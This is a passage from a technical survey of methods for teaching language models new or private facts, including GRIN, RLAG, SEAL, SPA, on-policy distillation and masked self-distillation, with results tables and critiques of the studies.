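So the argument still holds for facts the model doesn't know at all, where LUFFY's pull is about a thousandth of Golden-GRPO's. But Stage 1 makes many of the facts more probable before Stage 3 starts, and for those the difference is much smaller.

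### How the golden answer fades

The golden answer has less influence when more of the model's own rollouts are correct. With a simplified reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the golden answer's advantage is $(8-k)/9$ when $k$ of the eight rollouts are correct. It is 0.89 when every rollout fails and 0.44 when half succeed. The four correct rollouts then have the same advantage as the golden answer, so the model learns equally from its own wording. When all eight succeed, every advantage is 0 and training on that question stops.

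Hou and colleagues argue that this keeps the model from copying the golden answer's exact phrasing. The reward they actually use weakens the argument a little, because it depends partly on word overlap. A correct rollout in different words still scores below the golden answer, so training still favours the original phrasing somewhat.

They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, arguing that it would shrink the golden answer's advantage early in training. On their reward scale, the division would increase it. With a golden answer worth 2 and eight rollouts worth 0, the advantage is 1.78 without the division and 2.83 with it. Leaving it out does give such groups more weight relative to groups whose rewards barely differ.

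Hou and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 5, far above the 0.01 to 0.1 they call typical, because teaching new facts shifted the weights a great deal early in training. Lambert's formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty gives an estimate of the effect. A perfect answer earns 2, so the reward multiplies its probability by at most $e^{2/5}$, or about 1.5, compared with an answer that earns nothing. An expansion that the reference model gives once in 10,000 tries would rise to about 1.5 in 10,000. This limit doesn't apply to the golden-answer term, which is not part of the reward. On this estimate, the model has to learn nearly all the new information by imitation.

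### Two benchmarks: unknown facts and contradicted ones

Hou and colleagues built two sets of documents to test the method. One of them, BLANK, contains 776 encyclopedia-style documents about things Qwen3-4B does not know. Some are passages from TimeQA, an existing collection, with questions the model could not answer without the text. The rest are wiki pages that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

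COUNTER contains 252 documents that contradict what the model would otherwise write about their subjects. To make them, Hou and colleagues had the model write a short encyclopedia article on each subject. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then replaced the names, dates and numbers with consistent, invented ones. In one rewritten article, the video game *Resident Evil Village* comes from Aetheris Studios instead of Capcom and appears in 2034 instead of 2021. A company creates a milder conflict of this kind whenever it gives a familiar abbreviation its own meaning.

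Both benchmarks contain three kinds of question. Simple questions need one fact from one sentence. Multi-source questions need two to four separate facts in one answer. Inference questions require combining facts. For example, if a biologist was born in 1962 and became director of an institute in 2008, how old was she at the time?

The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent. The last column gives the share of COUNTER's simple questions for which at least one of five samples contained the model's old belief. Self-Tuning, the strongest of three SFT methods that Hou and colleagues compared, trains the model on varied exercises it generates from the documents.

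| Method | BLANK, simple | BLANK, multi-source | BLANK, inference | BLANK, average | COUNTER, average | Old belief returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no document | 11.43 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 4.33 | 2.33 | 89.92 |
| Plain GRPO in Stage 3 | 5.28 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.83 | 14.16 | 24.86 |
| SFT in Stage 3 | 27.57 | 5.46 | 9.29 | 14.11 | 19.38 | 39.63 |
| LUFFY in Stage 3 | 35.19 | 9.56 | 16.39 | 20.38 | 29.64 | 31.96 |
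| Self-Tuning | 54.54 | 11.26 | 7.10 | 24.30 | 24.59 | 38.14 |
| GRIN | 52.49 | 21.16 | 31.69 | 35.11 | 43.65 | 24.05 |
| Retrieval, untrained | 69.50 | 11.26 | 39.34 | 40.03 | 38.60 | 8.93 |
| Document in the prompt, untrained | 76.54 | 34.81 | 36.61 | 49.32 | 57.54 | 2.52 |

Plain GRPO did worse on BLANK than no training at all. This may be because the rewards had little to do with the facts. Wrong rollouts still differ in format and word overlap, so they receive different rewards, and training can favour answers that merely look like the golden one. Hou and colleagues instead attribute the result to the lack of any learning signal, which is less likely because the model would then have stayed the same.

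On COUNTER, plain GRPO suppressed the old beliefs about as well as GRIN but produced far fewer correct answers. A model can stop saying "Capcom" without learning "Aetheris Studios", so a low figure in the last column doesn't by itself mean that the new fact has replaced the old one. Even after training with GRIN, the old belief appeared in at least one of five samples for about a quarter of the questions.

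GRIN's lead over retrieval on COUNTER comes mostly from the multi-source questions, where GRIN scored roughly 34% and retrieval 7.34%. Retrieval fetched only three passages, which often isn't enough for a question about facts in several places. Retrieval was ahead by 16 points on COUNTER's simple questions. A company that mainly needs to look up single facts would be better off with retrieval, and one with harder questions could first try fetching more passages. Putting the document in the prompt, where it fits, beats everything else in the table on both averages.

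### Does the model absorb the facts?

Hou and colleagues claim that GRIN produces "absorption", meaning that the model can reason with a fact instead of only repeating it in the form it was trained on. The inference questions are their best evidence. Self-Tuning recalls slightly more single facts from BLANK than GRIN does, but it answers only 7.10% of the inference questions correctly, against GRIN's 31.69%. The untrained model gets 36.61% when given the document. Most of the inference scores are multiples of 1/183, so GRIN probably answers just nine fewer questions correctly than the untrained model with the document.

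GRIN improves on the SFT methods in the study, but it's less clear that reward caused the improvement. The golden answers state relevant facts before reaching a conclusion, and in Stage 3 the model is prompted to do the same. A model that has written down "born in 1962" and "director in 2008" only has to subtract. Some of GRIN's lead may come from practice in recalling the facts first.

The run that used SFT on the same Stage 2 answers is the best check on this, and it scored 9.29% on inference. But Hou and colleagues made that pool for reinforcement learning, and say they put coverage ahead of quality because noisy questions that "would mislead SFT training" could still be useful in reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore used data that they expected to work poorly for SFT. A better test would keep the golden-answer term, its fading weight and the KL penalty, and remove only the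 term for the model's own rollouts.

Reward could still help once SFT has taught the model to produce a fact occasionally. In the study of public facts discussed earlier, Yang and colleagues looked at questions that models got wrong before reinforcement learning. Training fixed 6 to 13% of the questions for which none of 128 samples had contained the right answer, and about 52% of those for which 9 to 16 samples had. If "quarantine release log" never appears before Stage 1 but appears in one sample in ten afterward, the rollouts in Stage 3 will sometimes succeed, and the reward can make the model produce the right answer more reliably.

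Part of what reinforcement learning adds may not be tied to particular facts at all. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, fine-tuned a model on one set of documents, ran reinforcement learning on top, and recorded how the second step had changed the weights. They then added that change to a copy of the model that had only been through SFT on different documents:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{new}}^{\text{SFT}} + \left(\theta_{\text{old}}^{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{old}}^{\text{SFT}}\right).$$

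The copy never had any reinforcement learning on its own documents, yet its accuracy on questions about long texts rose by 8.0 points. In a test where the model had to use software tools from memory, the success rate rose by 10.3 points on average.

The same researchers found that SFT and reinforcement learning changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions, while two separate SFT runs changed them in noticeably similar ways. This suggests that SFT stores the facts and reinforcement learning teaches a fairly general skill of using stored facts. GRIN's inference scores are at least as consistent with this explanation as with the idea that reward stores the facts more deeply.

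The evidence for GRIN is also narrow. With Llama-3.2-3B, the only other model Hou and colleagues tried, GRIN averaged 30.45% on COUNTER against 27.23% for Self-Tuning, a lead of about 3 points, compared with 19 on Qwen3-4B. Both models are small, all the documents are encyclopedia-style text, and each model went through a single round of training. A company's documents change every month, and Hou and colleagues say they don't know whether later rounds would erase earlier facts.

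The paper also reports no test of unrelated abilities, either in the main text or in its seven appendices. The large KL penalty may well have protected the model's other abilities, but there are no before-and-after scores in mathematics, code or general knowledge to confirm this. COUNTER would also have been well suited to testing for spillover, since a model that now credits *Resident Evil Village* to Aetheris Studios might also credit Capcom's other games to that studio.

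### RLAG: preferring the answer given with the document

*Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RLAG (reinforcement learning from augmented generation). The model answers each multiple-choice question twice, once with retrieved passages in the prompt and once without. Training treats the answer given with the passages as the better one, rather than supplying the correct answer.

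Call the passages $Z$, the answer given with them $y_w$ and the unaided answer $y_l$. Leaving out caps on two of the terms, the loss for a question $x$ is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta_z \sum_{z \in Z} \ell(z) + \beta\,\ell(y_w \mid x, Z) - \beta\,\ell(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability that the model gives a text, averaged over its tokens, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the aided answer should win. The two $\beta$s set how much the passages and the answers count.

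The first term rewards the model for giving the passages a high probability, which amounts to mid-training. The second raises the probability of the better answer, but only while the passages are in the prompt. The third makes the unaided answer less likely without training the model toward a particular replacement. So the facts enter the weights almost entirely through the first term, again by imitation. Nie and colleagues similarly say that the rewards for the answers guide training but do not embed knowledge directly. They switch those rewards off when the two answers agree, and then train on the passages alone.

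RLAG taught new facts much better than mid-training did, with or without SFT. Nie and colleagues wrote questions about events after the models' training data ends, such as the 2025 German election. Llama-3.1-8B answered 30.2% correctly before training, 29.6% after mid-training on the documents, 35.8% after mid-training and SFT, and 54.9% after RLAG. The example question has five options, so guessing would get about 20%.

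Some of this lead probably comes from repetition. The collection on current events is 51,500 tokens, and each of the 1,300 training questions came with up to 1,000 tokens of passages. RLAG could therefore go over an average passage about 25 times in each pass through the questions, while mid-training went over it once per pass. RLAG also took 8 GPU-hours, compared with about 1 for mid-training and SFT together. A mid-training run with the same number of repetitions would be a fairer comparison.

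Nie and colleagues also tested whether training made the model worse at explaining its correct answers. On medical exam questions, the model explained 5.1% of its correct answers badly before training. RLAG raised that share to 6.8%, and the other methods raised it to between 13.4% and 23.2%. When they replaced the model's own aided answer with the official answer, the share of questions the model both answered correctly and explained well fell from 32.4% to 4.24%. In one case, the model was asked to explain its answer and replied that it had been wrong.

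This result may not apply to GRIN, even though GRIN also supplies an answer. The official answer here was a bare multiple-choice option, while GRIN's golden answers are in the model's own words and begin with the recalled facts. The damage was also much smaller in law and absent in astronomy. Supplying an answer that resembles what the model would write with the document open is probably safer than supplying a bare label.

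### SEAL: learning to write study notes

SEAL (self-adapting language models) uses reinforcement learning for a different job. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better notes for its own fine-tuning. One step goes like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, by default a list of implications.
2. The trainer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the notes.
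3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The copy's accuracy becomes the reward for the notes.

This avoids the problem of facts that the model never guesses, because the passage is in the prompt when the model writes. Even its first attempts contain some of the right facts, and some sets of notes teach the copy more than others, so their rewards differ from the start. The model learns from these rewards how to write notes, while the copy still learns the facts by SFT. A company would need questions and answers for the passages it uses to train the note-writer, but not for later documents.

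The loop is slow because each reward requires fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Zweiger and colleagues found GRPO unstable in this setting, so they used a simpler method. The model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and they then trained it to produce the set that had taught the copy best. They ran two rounds, each of which took 750 fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two high-end GPUs.

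Without training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7% of questions about passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia extracts with questions. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised accuracy only to 33.5%. Accuracy was 39.7% with notes the model wrote before reinforcement learning, 46.3% with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1, and 47.0% with SEAL's notes. When the model had to learn 200 passages at once, SEAL reached 43.8%.

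An appendix makes this look less impressive. Without any reinforcement learning, asking the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4%, and asking for a *long* list of implications gave 49.3%. Both beat SEAL's main result, so a better prompt could have provided much of what the model learned from two rounds of training. Reinforcement learning still helped on top of the better prompts, and raised the rewriting version to 55.6%. Zweiger and colleagues put the gain at roughly 6 to 11 points in every case, although the long-list prompt gained only 2.5 over the two rounds.

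Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let a newer model, Qwen3-8B, write its own instructions for making the notes and choose some of the training settings. The best version peaked at 45.1%, against 50.3% for the human-written rewriting prompt in the same setup. The model's instructions soon became very similar to one another, so it stopped exploring.

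Zweiger and colleagues also tested forgetting, though only of facts the model had learned through SEAL. They updated one model on a series of passages and kept retesting it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell as the model was trained on new ones.

### SPA: seven fixed prompts and much more text

If a better prompt can match SEAL's reinforcement learning, a company might not need that step. A separate team tested this in *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), using the same 200 SQuAD passages and the same model as SEAL. SPA (scaling prompt-engineered augmentation) uses no reinforcement learning. A model rewrites each passage many times using seven fixed prompts for outputs such as key concepts, case studies, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. The target model then trains on all the resulting text by next-token prediction.

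SEAL's notes were better while there were few of them. SPA overtook them by about 27 rewrites per passage, and the gap kept growing. At 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the original passages, the results were:

| Training text | Accuracy on SQuAD without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 31.31% |
| SEAL's notes | 74.23% |
| Plain rephrasing | 86.86% |
| Question-answer pairs | 89.63% |
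| SPA | 91.27% |
| None, but with the passage in the prompt | 91.38% |

Even plain rephrasing beat the notes SEAL produced after reinforcement learning by more than 12 points. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in the diversity of SEAL's notes. Repetitive text compresses well, and SEAL's notes compressed about 19-fold, compared with 5-fold for plain rephrasing and 4-fold for SPA. SEAL's training kept only the set of notes that worked best on its own, so it didn't reward the model for writing new sets that differed from earlier ones.

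SPA's variety of prompts explains only a little of its lead. One of its seven prompts is a request for implications, like SEAL's default prompt. With that prompt alone, SPA reached 85.52% using 22 million tokens, well above SEAL's result with 120 million. The two prompts are worded differently, but the comparison suggests that training the note-writer was itself harmful at this scale.

SPA also casts doubt on a claim about GRIN. Hou and colleagues trained their SFT baselines for up to 50 passes, saw no improvement after about 15, and concluded that more computation can't improve imitation past a certain point. But they were repeating the same data, while Tang and colleagues kept adding new wordings and came within a fraction of a point of the score with the passage in the prompt. Imitation also worked on questions that combine several news articles, where SPA raised the same model's score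 from 60.91% to 86.64%. The two groups used different models and tests, so these figures can't show which method is better, but they do suggest that Hou and colleagues' baselines stopped improving because the training text had too little variety.

Generating all that text costs money. The 200 passages come to only about 30,000 tokens, which would fit in a single prompt for many current models. At SPA's largest ratio, a company with 10 million tokens of documents would need 40 billion tokens of rewrites. SPA had already reached 87.68% at 22 million tokens, so the company could get most of the benefit for less, but it would still need more than 700 tokens of training text for every token in its documents.

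## An assistant for one company's internal documents

Teaching a model a company's documents is of limited use if the model can no longer follow instructions afterwards. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, measures both knowledge of the documents and instruction following. The lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still behaved as well as Qwen3-8B, the public model it started from. Mid-training on the documents taught the model some of the facts but made it worse at following instructions. A second stage of training, which used no company documents, restored part of that ability.

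The lab gave each version of the model two tests. One was a set of questions about the internal documents, which the model had to answer from memory. The other was IF-eval, a public test of how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 300 words or avoiding commas.

| Version of the model | Internal questions | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as released | 18% | 85% |
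| After mid-training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After mid-training on 70% documents and 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same, followed by on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Qwen3-8B had no access to the documents, so its 18% must come from guessing. The final model still got more than half of the internal questions wrong. The lab doesn't report Qwen3-8B's score with the relevant document in its prompt, the comparison a company would most want to see.

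The table also shows that mixing in chat data prevented most of the damage to the model's behaviour. Mid-training on documents alone lowered the IF-eval score by 40 points. With chat data mixed in, the score fell by only 6 points, and distillation then recovered 4 of those. The lab reports no attempt to distil the model that had fallen to 45%, so the experiment doesn't show whether distillation can repair severe damage.

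### Why chat data and LoRA didn't prevent the loss

The usual way to limit forgetting in mid-training is to mix in some of the model's original pretraining text. The lab didn't have Qwen3's, so it instead used prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chats and instructions, with answers generated by Qwen3-8B. These answers protected Qwen3-8B's chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did.

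With at least 30% chat data, the model kept most of its instruction following, but no mixture kept all of it. The instruction-following score fell even when the training data was 100% chat, so imitating stored answers must do some harm by itself. Chat data also takes the place of documents, which is probably why the score on internal questions fell from 43% to 36%.

The lab also tried LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. The LoRA version learned less from the documents and still lost some of its instruction following. An adapter limits how much the model can change, but it's active on every prompt, including those that have nothing to do with the company.

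The lab suggests that Qwen3-8B's behaviour was fragile because reinforcement learning produced it by changing only small parts of the network. It cites earlier research to support this explanation but doesn't test it on its own model.

### On-policy distillation step by step

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the student is the model after mid-training and the teacher is the original Qwen3-8B. One step works like this:

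1. The trainer draws a general chat prompt from Tulu 3.
2. The student writes an answer.
3. The teacher reads the answer and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token at that point.
4. Each token gets a reward, which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student did and negative if it finds it less likely.
5. The update works as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with a separate reward for each token.

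For the token $x_t$ that follows the text $x_{<t}$, the reward is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student. Averaged over the tokens the student might write at that point, this is the negative reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim \pi_\theta}[r_t] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}).$$

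Reverse KL averages over what the student writes. Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, and this difference matters a lot for learning facts.

Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question and wants the answer in lowercase. The student writes two tokens, "Yes" and a full stop. The student gave "Yes" a probability of 0.8, but the teacher, which follows the instruction, gives it only 0.02. The reward is $\ln(0.02/0.8)$, or about −3.7. The student gave the full stop a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6, so its reward is $\ln(0.6/0.5)$, or about +0.2. Training therefore strongly lowers the probability of "Yes" and barely changes that of the full stop. A pass/fail grader would have given both tokens the same negative advantage.

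If the student had instead written "yes", which had a probability of 0.1 under the student and 0.97 under the teacher, the reward would have been about +2.3.

The method keeps the KL penalty from ordinary reinforcement learning and removes the other reward. Thinking Machines Lab says that in code that already has the penalty, switching to the method can take a one-line change that swaps in a different reference model. *Distillation*, the lab's instructions for running the method, reports that there is no reward for correctness or format and that IF-eval scores recovered within about 100 steps. With the lab's setting of 64 prompts per step and four answers per prompt, 100 steps produce 25,600 answers.

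Distillation is this quick because it rewards every token. In a separate mathematics experiment, the lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy matched the trained model's performance in fewer than 10 steps.

The rewards measure what the teacher would have written, which isn't always true. In the lab's example, a small model has to say how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The model treats this as arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher penalises the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong but not the wrong answer at the end, because that answer follows predictably from the earlier reasoning.

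### What the older copy can teach

The teacher here only has to be better than the student at what the student has lost, although a teacher normally has to be a stronger model. The original Qwen3-8B can fill this role because it still scores 85% on IF-eval. A company that trains an open model already has the original weights, so it doesn't need to find another teacher or write a grader that defines good behaviour.

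But the old model, which is the teacher, was not trained on the company's documents. Suppose mid-training has taught the student to give "quarantine" a probability of 0.5 as the first word in the expansion of QRL, while the old model still gives it 0.0001. If a distillation prompt asked about QRL, the correct word would earn a reward of $\ln(0.0001/0.5)$, or about −8.5, so distillation would train the student to forget the acronym.

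The lab avoids this by using only prompts unrelated to its documents. Mid-training supplies the facts, and distillation restores the behaviour in conversations where the facts don't come up. To repair how its assistant answers questions about the documents, a company would need a different teacher, or the same teacher with the documents in its prompt.

It's surprising, then, that the score on internal questions rose from 36% to 41% during distillation, which the lab calls positive transfer. Neither the prompts nor the teacher contained the facts, so the student must already have learned them in mid-training. It may have become better at answering the question asked. Some of the rise could also be due to chance, since the lab gives one score per model, without a margin of error or the number of questions.

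### Does reinforcement learning only shape behaviour?

The lab concludes from its results and earlier research that reinforcement learning in general "only shapes behavior" and can't teach new knowledge well. It says that SFT can make new words probable, and training with reverse KL can then only choose among words the model already sometimes produces.

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested this with invented facts. They made 25 tables, each defining an operation on pairs of digits. The entries were random digits, so a model could only memorise them. The student learned 20 of the tables. One teacher knew all 25, while another knew only the student's 20 but could combine them in more complicated calculations.

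Distillation with reverse KL passed on the skill but very little of the knowledge. Across four models, average accuracy on new kinds of calculation reached 79.10%, compared with 0.72% for students whose teacher lacked the skill. Accuracy on single questions about the five unknown tables reached only 13.12%. The result was similar for real facts. Tang and Yang trained a teacher to 84.55% accuracy on 809 questions about events and other facts from 2026. The student practised on the same questions under this teacher, and its accuracy fell from 11.25% to 9.64%.

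They then changed only the direction of the KL divergence. With forward KL, accuracy on the unknown tables rose from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. The students were still writing their own answers, so on-policy training hadn't caused the earlier failure to learn the facts.

The acronym shows why the direction of the KL divergence matters. Suppose the teacher gives the correct word, "quarantine", a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.0001, and both put the rest on "quality". Forward KL pushes up the student's raw score for "quarantine" in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, which is about 0.9. With reverse KL, the push scales with the student's own probability for the word, so it is only about 0.001, or roughly 800 times weaker.

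Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, taught a model facts while it trained on its own answers. Their teacher was a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. The facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen:

| Method | Answers with every detail correct |
|---|---|
| Mid-training on the articles | 9% |
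| SFT on questions and answers | 80% |
| Self-distillation, with the article in the teacher's prompt | 75% |
| Self-distillation, with the article and the answer in the teacher's prompt | 89% |
| No training, with the right article in the model's prompt | 91% |

This doesn't contradict Tang and Yang, because Shenfeld and colleagues report that forward KL worked best in practice. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) also found that self-distillation taught invented facts much better with forward KL than with reverse KL.

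The lab's claim is therefore right about training that only scores what the model writes, whether with a grader or with reverse KL, but it doesn't hold for every method that includes reinforcement learning. GRIN is another exception, because Hou and colleagues added a correct answer to the model's own rollouts.

The gap between mid-training and SFT in the table also suggests that the lab's model might have learned more if the lab had first rewritten its documents as questions and answers. Similarly, training on SPA's rewrites worked better than training on the original passages.

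### Training a model on its own answers

The fall in IF-eval with 100% chat data is strange, because Qwen3-8B had written that data itself. To investigate, the lab used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers to Tulu 3 prompts, and the model's IF-eval score also fell. The lab says this happens at any practical learning rate (the size of each training step).

In theory there is nothing to learn from such data. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, the average SFT loss on its answers is

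$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = H(\pi_0) + \text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where $H(\pi_0)$ is a constant. The loss is lowest when the model hasn't changed at all.

But each batch is a finite sample. If the model begins half its answers with "Sure", a batch of 64 might contain 36 such answers instead of 32, and training on it makes "Sure" slightly more likely. The model now differs from the one that wrote the data, so the remaining answers are slightly off-policy. The lab suggests that errors then build up over long answers, as they do in other off-policy training.

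On-policy distillation avoids this problem because when student and teacher are identical, they give every token the same probability, so every reward is exactly zero. In SFT the updates cancel out only on average, so each batch still changes the model.

If this explanation is right, smaller steps should also do less damage, because each unrepresentative batch would change the model less. The lab used the learning rate it had already tuned for practical performance in the document experiment. Gradually lowering the rate stopped the score from declining indefinitely, but the score didn't recover before training ended.

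*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a related comparison that only weakly supports the lab. In one baseline, SFT trained a model on successful answers to coding problems from a copy of itself that had extra information. This model averaged 41.4 on tests of other abilities, against 42.4 after on-policy self-distillation, but it scored slightly higher on IF-eval, with 83.7 against 83.2.

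### Replications and criticisms

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar damage from training on specialised material. After SFT on nutrition data, the share of non-food queries that Qwen3-8B acknowledged fell from 99.6% to 10.7%.

The size of the loss varies a lot between models. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several ways of teaching a model documents and then measured six general abilities, including instruction following. Every method caused some loss, averaging 7 to 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1 to 3 points for Qwen3.

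Results for the repair are more mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues tried the lab's recipe on models that had learned new skills through SFT, and it restored only part of what the models had lost. They had chosen the SFT settings that gave the best score on the new skill, which may have left more damage to repair.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the report on Evon, a model for Indian languages, is more encouraging. Training against a model that judged its answers had made Evon worse at tasks such as translation and short factual answers. Distillation from an earlier copy of Evon recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks, although the prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It also lowered scores by 2.6 points on IF-eval and by 4.8 on school mathematics in Indian languages. Distillation pulls the model towards the earlier copy's behaviour everywhere,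 including where the model had improved. Evon's developers used an equal mix of forward and reverse KL, so this isn't an exact replication.

Large developers use the method too. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the makers of GLM-5 finish training by distilling from an earlier copy of the model to recover abilities lost between stages of reinforcement learning. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes using on-policy distillation on 200,000 general questions to restore Qwen3's original abilities after training it for recommendations.

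The most serious criticism is that a lower learning rate might have prevented much of the damage. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the tool-use experiment of Shenfeld and colleagues with different SFT settings. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's other abilities. With settings chosen for both learning the new task and retaining other abilities, SFT was competitive with on-policy self-distillation.

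Joshi and colleagues didn't train on company documents, and a lower learning rate might teach fewer arbitrary facts. But the lab's experiment can't rule out their explanation. A company could test it cheaply by running mid-training at several learning rates and measuring both knowledge and instruction following after each run.

Wu and colleagues use no on-policy training. They take a copy of the model from before post-training, train it on the new facts, and add a scaled version of the weight change to the finished assistant. Tang, Wang and Zhang transferred the effect of reinforcement learning between models in much the same way.

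They also leave out the small part of the change that would most disturb the assistant's existing abilities. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned almost all of 1,125 invented facts and did at least as well as before on three mathematics competitions. The result is promising, but the training data also included 1,533 worked mathematics solutions, and the researchers didn't test instruction following after teaching the facts. A company would also need access to an earlier copy of the model.

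Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in this research because it sells Tinker, the training service it used for these experiments. Its product page, *Tinker*, lists the work of Shenfeld and colleagues among its customer examples. The lab has published its distillation code, but anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to supply their own documents and mid-trained model. The lab also proposes alternating between mid-training on new documents and distillation to keep an assistant up to date, but it reports only one round.

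## A spelling rule the model would never produce by itself

Thinking Machines Lab's teacher was an older copy of the model, so it could restore lost behaviour but had no information about the company. In self-distillation, the teacher is the model itself with extra information, such as a hint, in its prompt. Applied Compute, a firm that trains custom models for businesses, uses this method for material such as document formats that don't appear on the public web. *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation* (Feng and Vaid, 2026) tested it on a stand-in for such a format, in which Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to write "pinapple" for "pineapple".

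The untrained model never wrote "pinapple" in the test, so ordinary reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. The spelling rule stands in for a company's private material, but it is easier to learn than most such material. "Pinapple" is a common typo that the model has probably seen in pretraining, and the rule can be explained in one sentence.

### How a hint becomes a training signal

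One training step works like this:

1. The student receives an ordinary question, such as a request for pancake toppings other than maple syrup.
2. It answers and suggests, say, grilled pineapple.
3. The same model, now acting as the teacher, receives the question with a postscript that asks it to feature "pinapple" and always spell it that way.
4. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and computes, at each token, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
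5. The update moves the student's probabilities, computed without the hint, towards the teacher's.

If $x$ is the question, $x'$ the question with the hint and $y$ an answer of $R$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\sum_{k \in K_i} \pi_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<i}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(k \mid x', y_{<i})},$$

where $K_i$ is the set of 500 tokens that the student finds most likely at position $i$. This is the reverse KL divergence that Thinking Machines Lab used as a reward, but the lab scored only the token the student had written. Here the student can learn about "pinapple" without ever writing it, as long as the misspelling is among the 500 candidates.

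As with the acronym, reverse KL gives only a weak push towards a word that the student finds unlikely. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* derives the size of the push on the raw score of a token $a$:

$$\pi_\theta(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} + \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})\right].$$

A weak push can still be enough to teach a convention. Feng and Vaid combined 1,000 questions about tropical food with eight wordings of the hint, and all 8,000 combinations push the model toward "pinapple". The push also grows as "pinapple" becomes more likely. By contrast, in a glossary of 2,000 acronyms, only the few questions about each acronym would push the model toward its expansion.

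### Training on at most five tokens

Plain self-distillation trains on every token of the answer, including many where the hint has changed something other than the spelling. In one example, the teacher would have opened with "Absolutely" where the student wrote "That". Feng and Vaid's own version adds a relevance mask, which leaves most such tokens out:

1. A program finds the 20 positions where the student's and teacher's log-probabilities differ most.
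2. A judge, which can be a small language model such as GPT-5 mini, reads both prompts and the answer. It selects up to five of those positions that have most to do with the rule.
3. The loss covers only the selected positions.

Masked training reached its plateau within 90 steps, compared with 150 for the plain version. But running the judge takes time, so masked training took only about 5% fewer hours.

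### Use of the rule, and pineapple where nobody asked for it

Feng and Vaid ran both versions for 300 steps with the original model as the teacher. They then made the trained student the new teacher, kept the hint, and trained for 30 more steps. For comparison, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers by Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, after replacing every "pineapple" with "pinapple". They repeated this SFT run with answers written by Qwen3-4B.

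They measured spillover as specificity, the share of questions unrelated to food that the model answers without mentioning pineapple in either spelling. All scores in the table are percentages. GSM8K and DAPO are sets of math problems (DAPO is also the name of a separate training method), and the last two columns are exams covering many subjects.

| Method | Uses "pinapple" | Uses only "pinapple" | Specificity | GSM8K | DAPO | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
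|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 16.6 | 55.6 | 34.2 |
| SFT on Haiku's answers | 70 | 67 | 100 | 89.5 | 12.5 | 57.4 | 31.2 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 85 | 84 | 100 | 93.0 | 14.5 | 56.2 | 33.2 |
| Plain self-distillation, 300 steps | 98 | 43 | 93 | 93.0 | 15.2 | 56.4 | 33.3 |
| Masked self-distillation, 300 steps | 97 | 47 | 100 | 94.0 | 14.1 | 57.2 | 34.1 |
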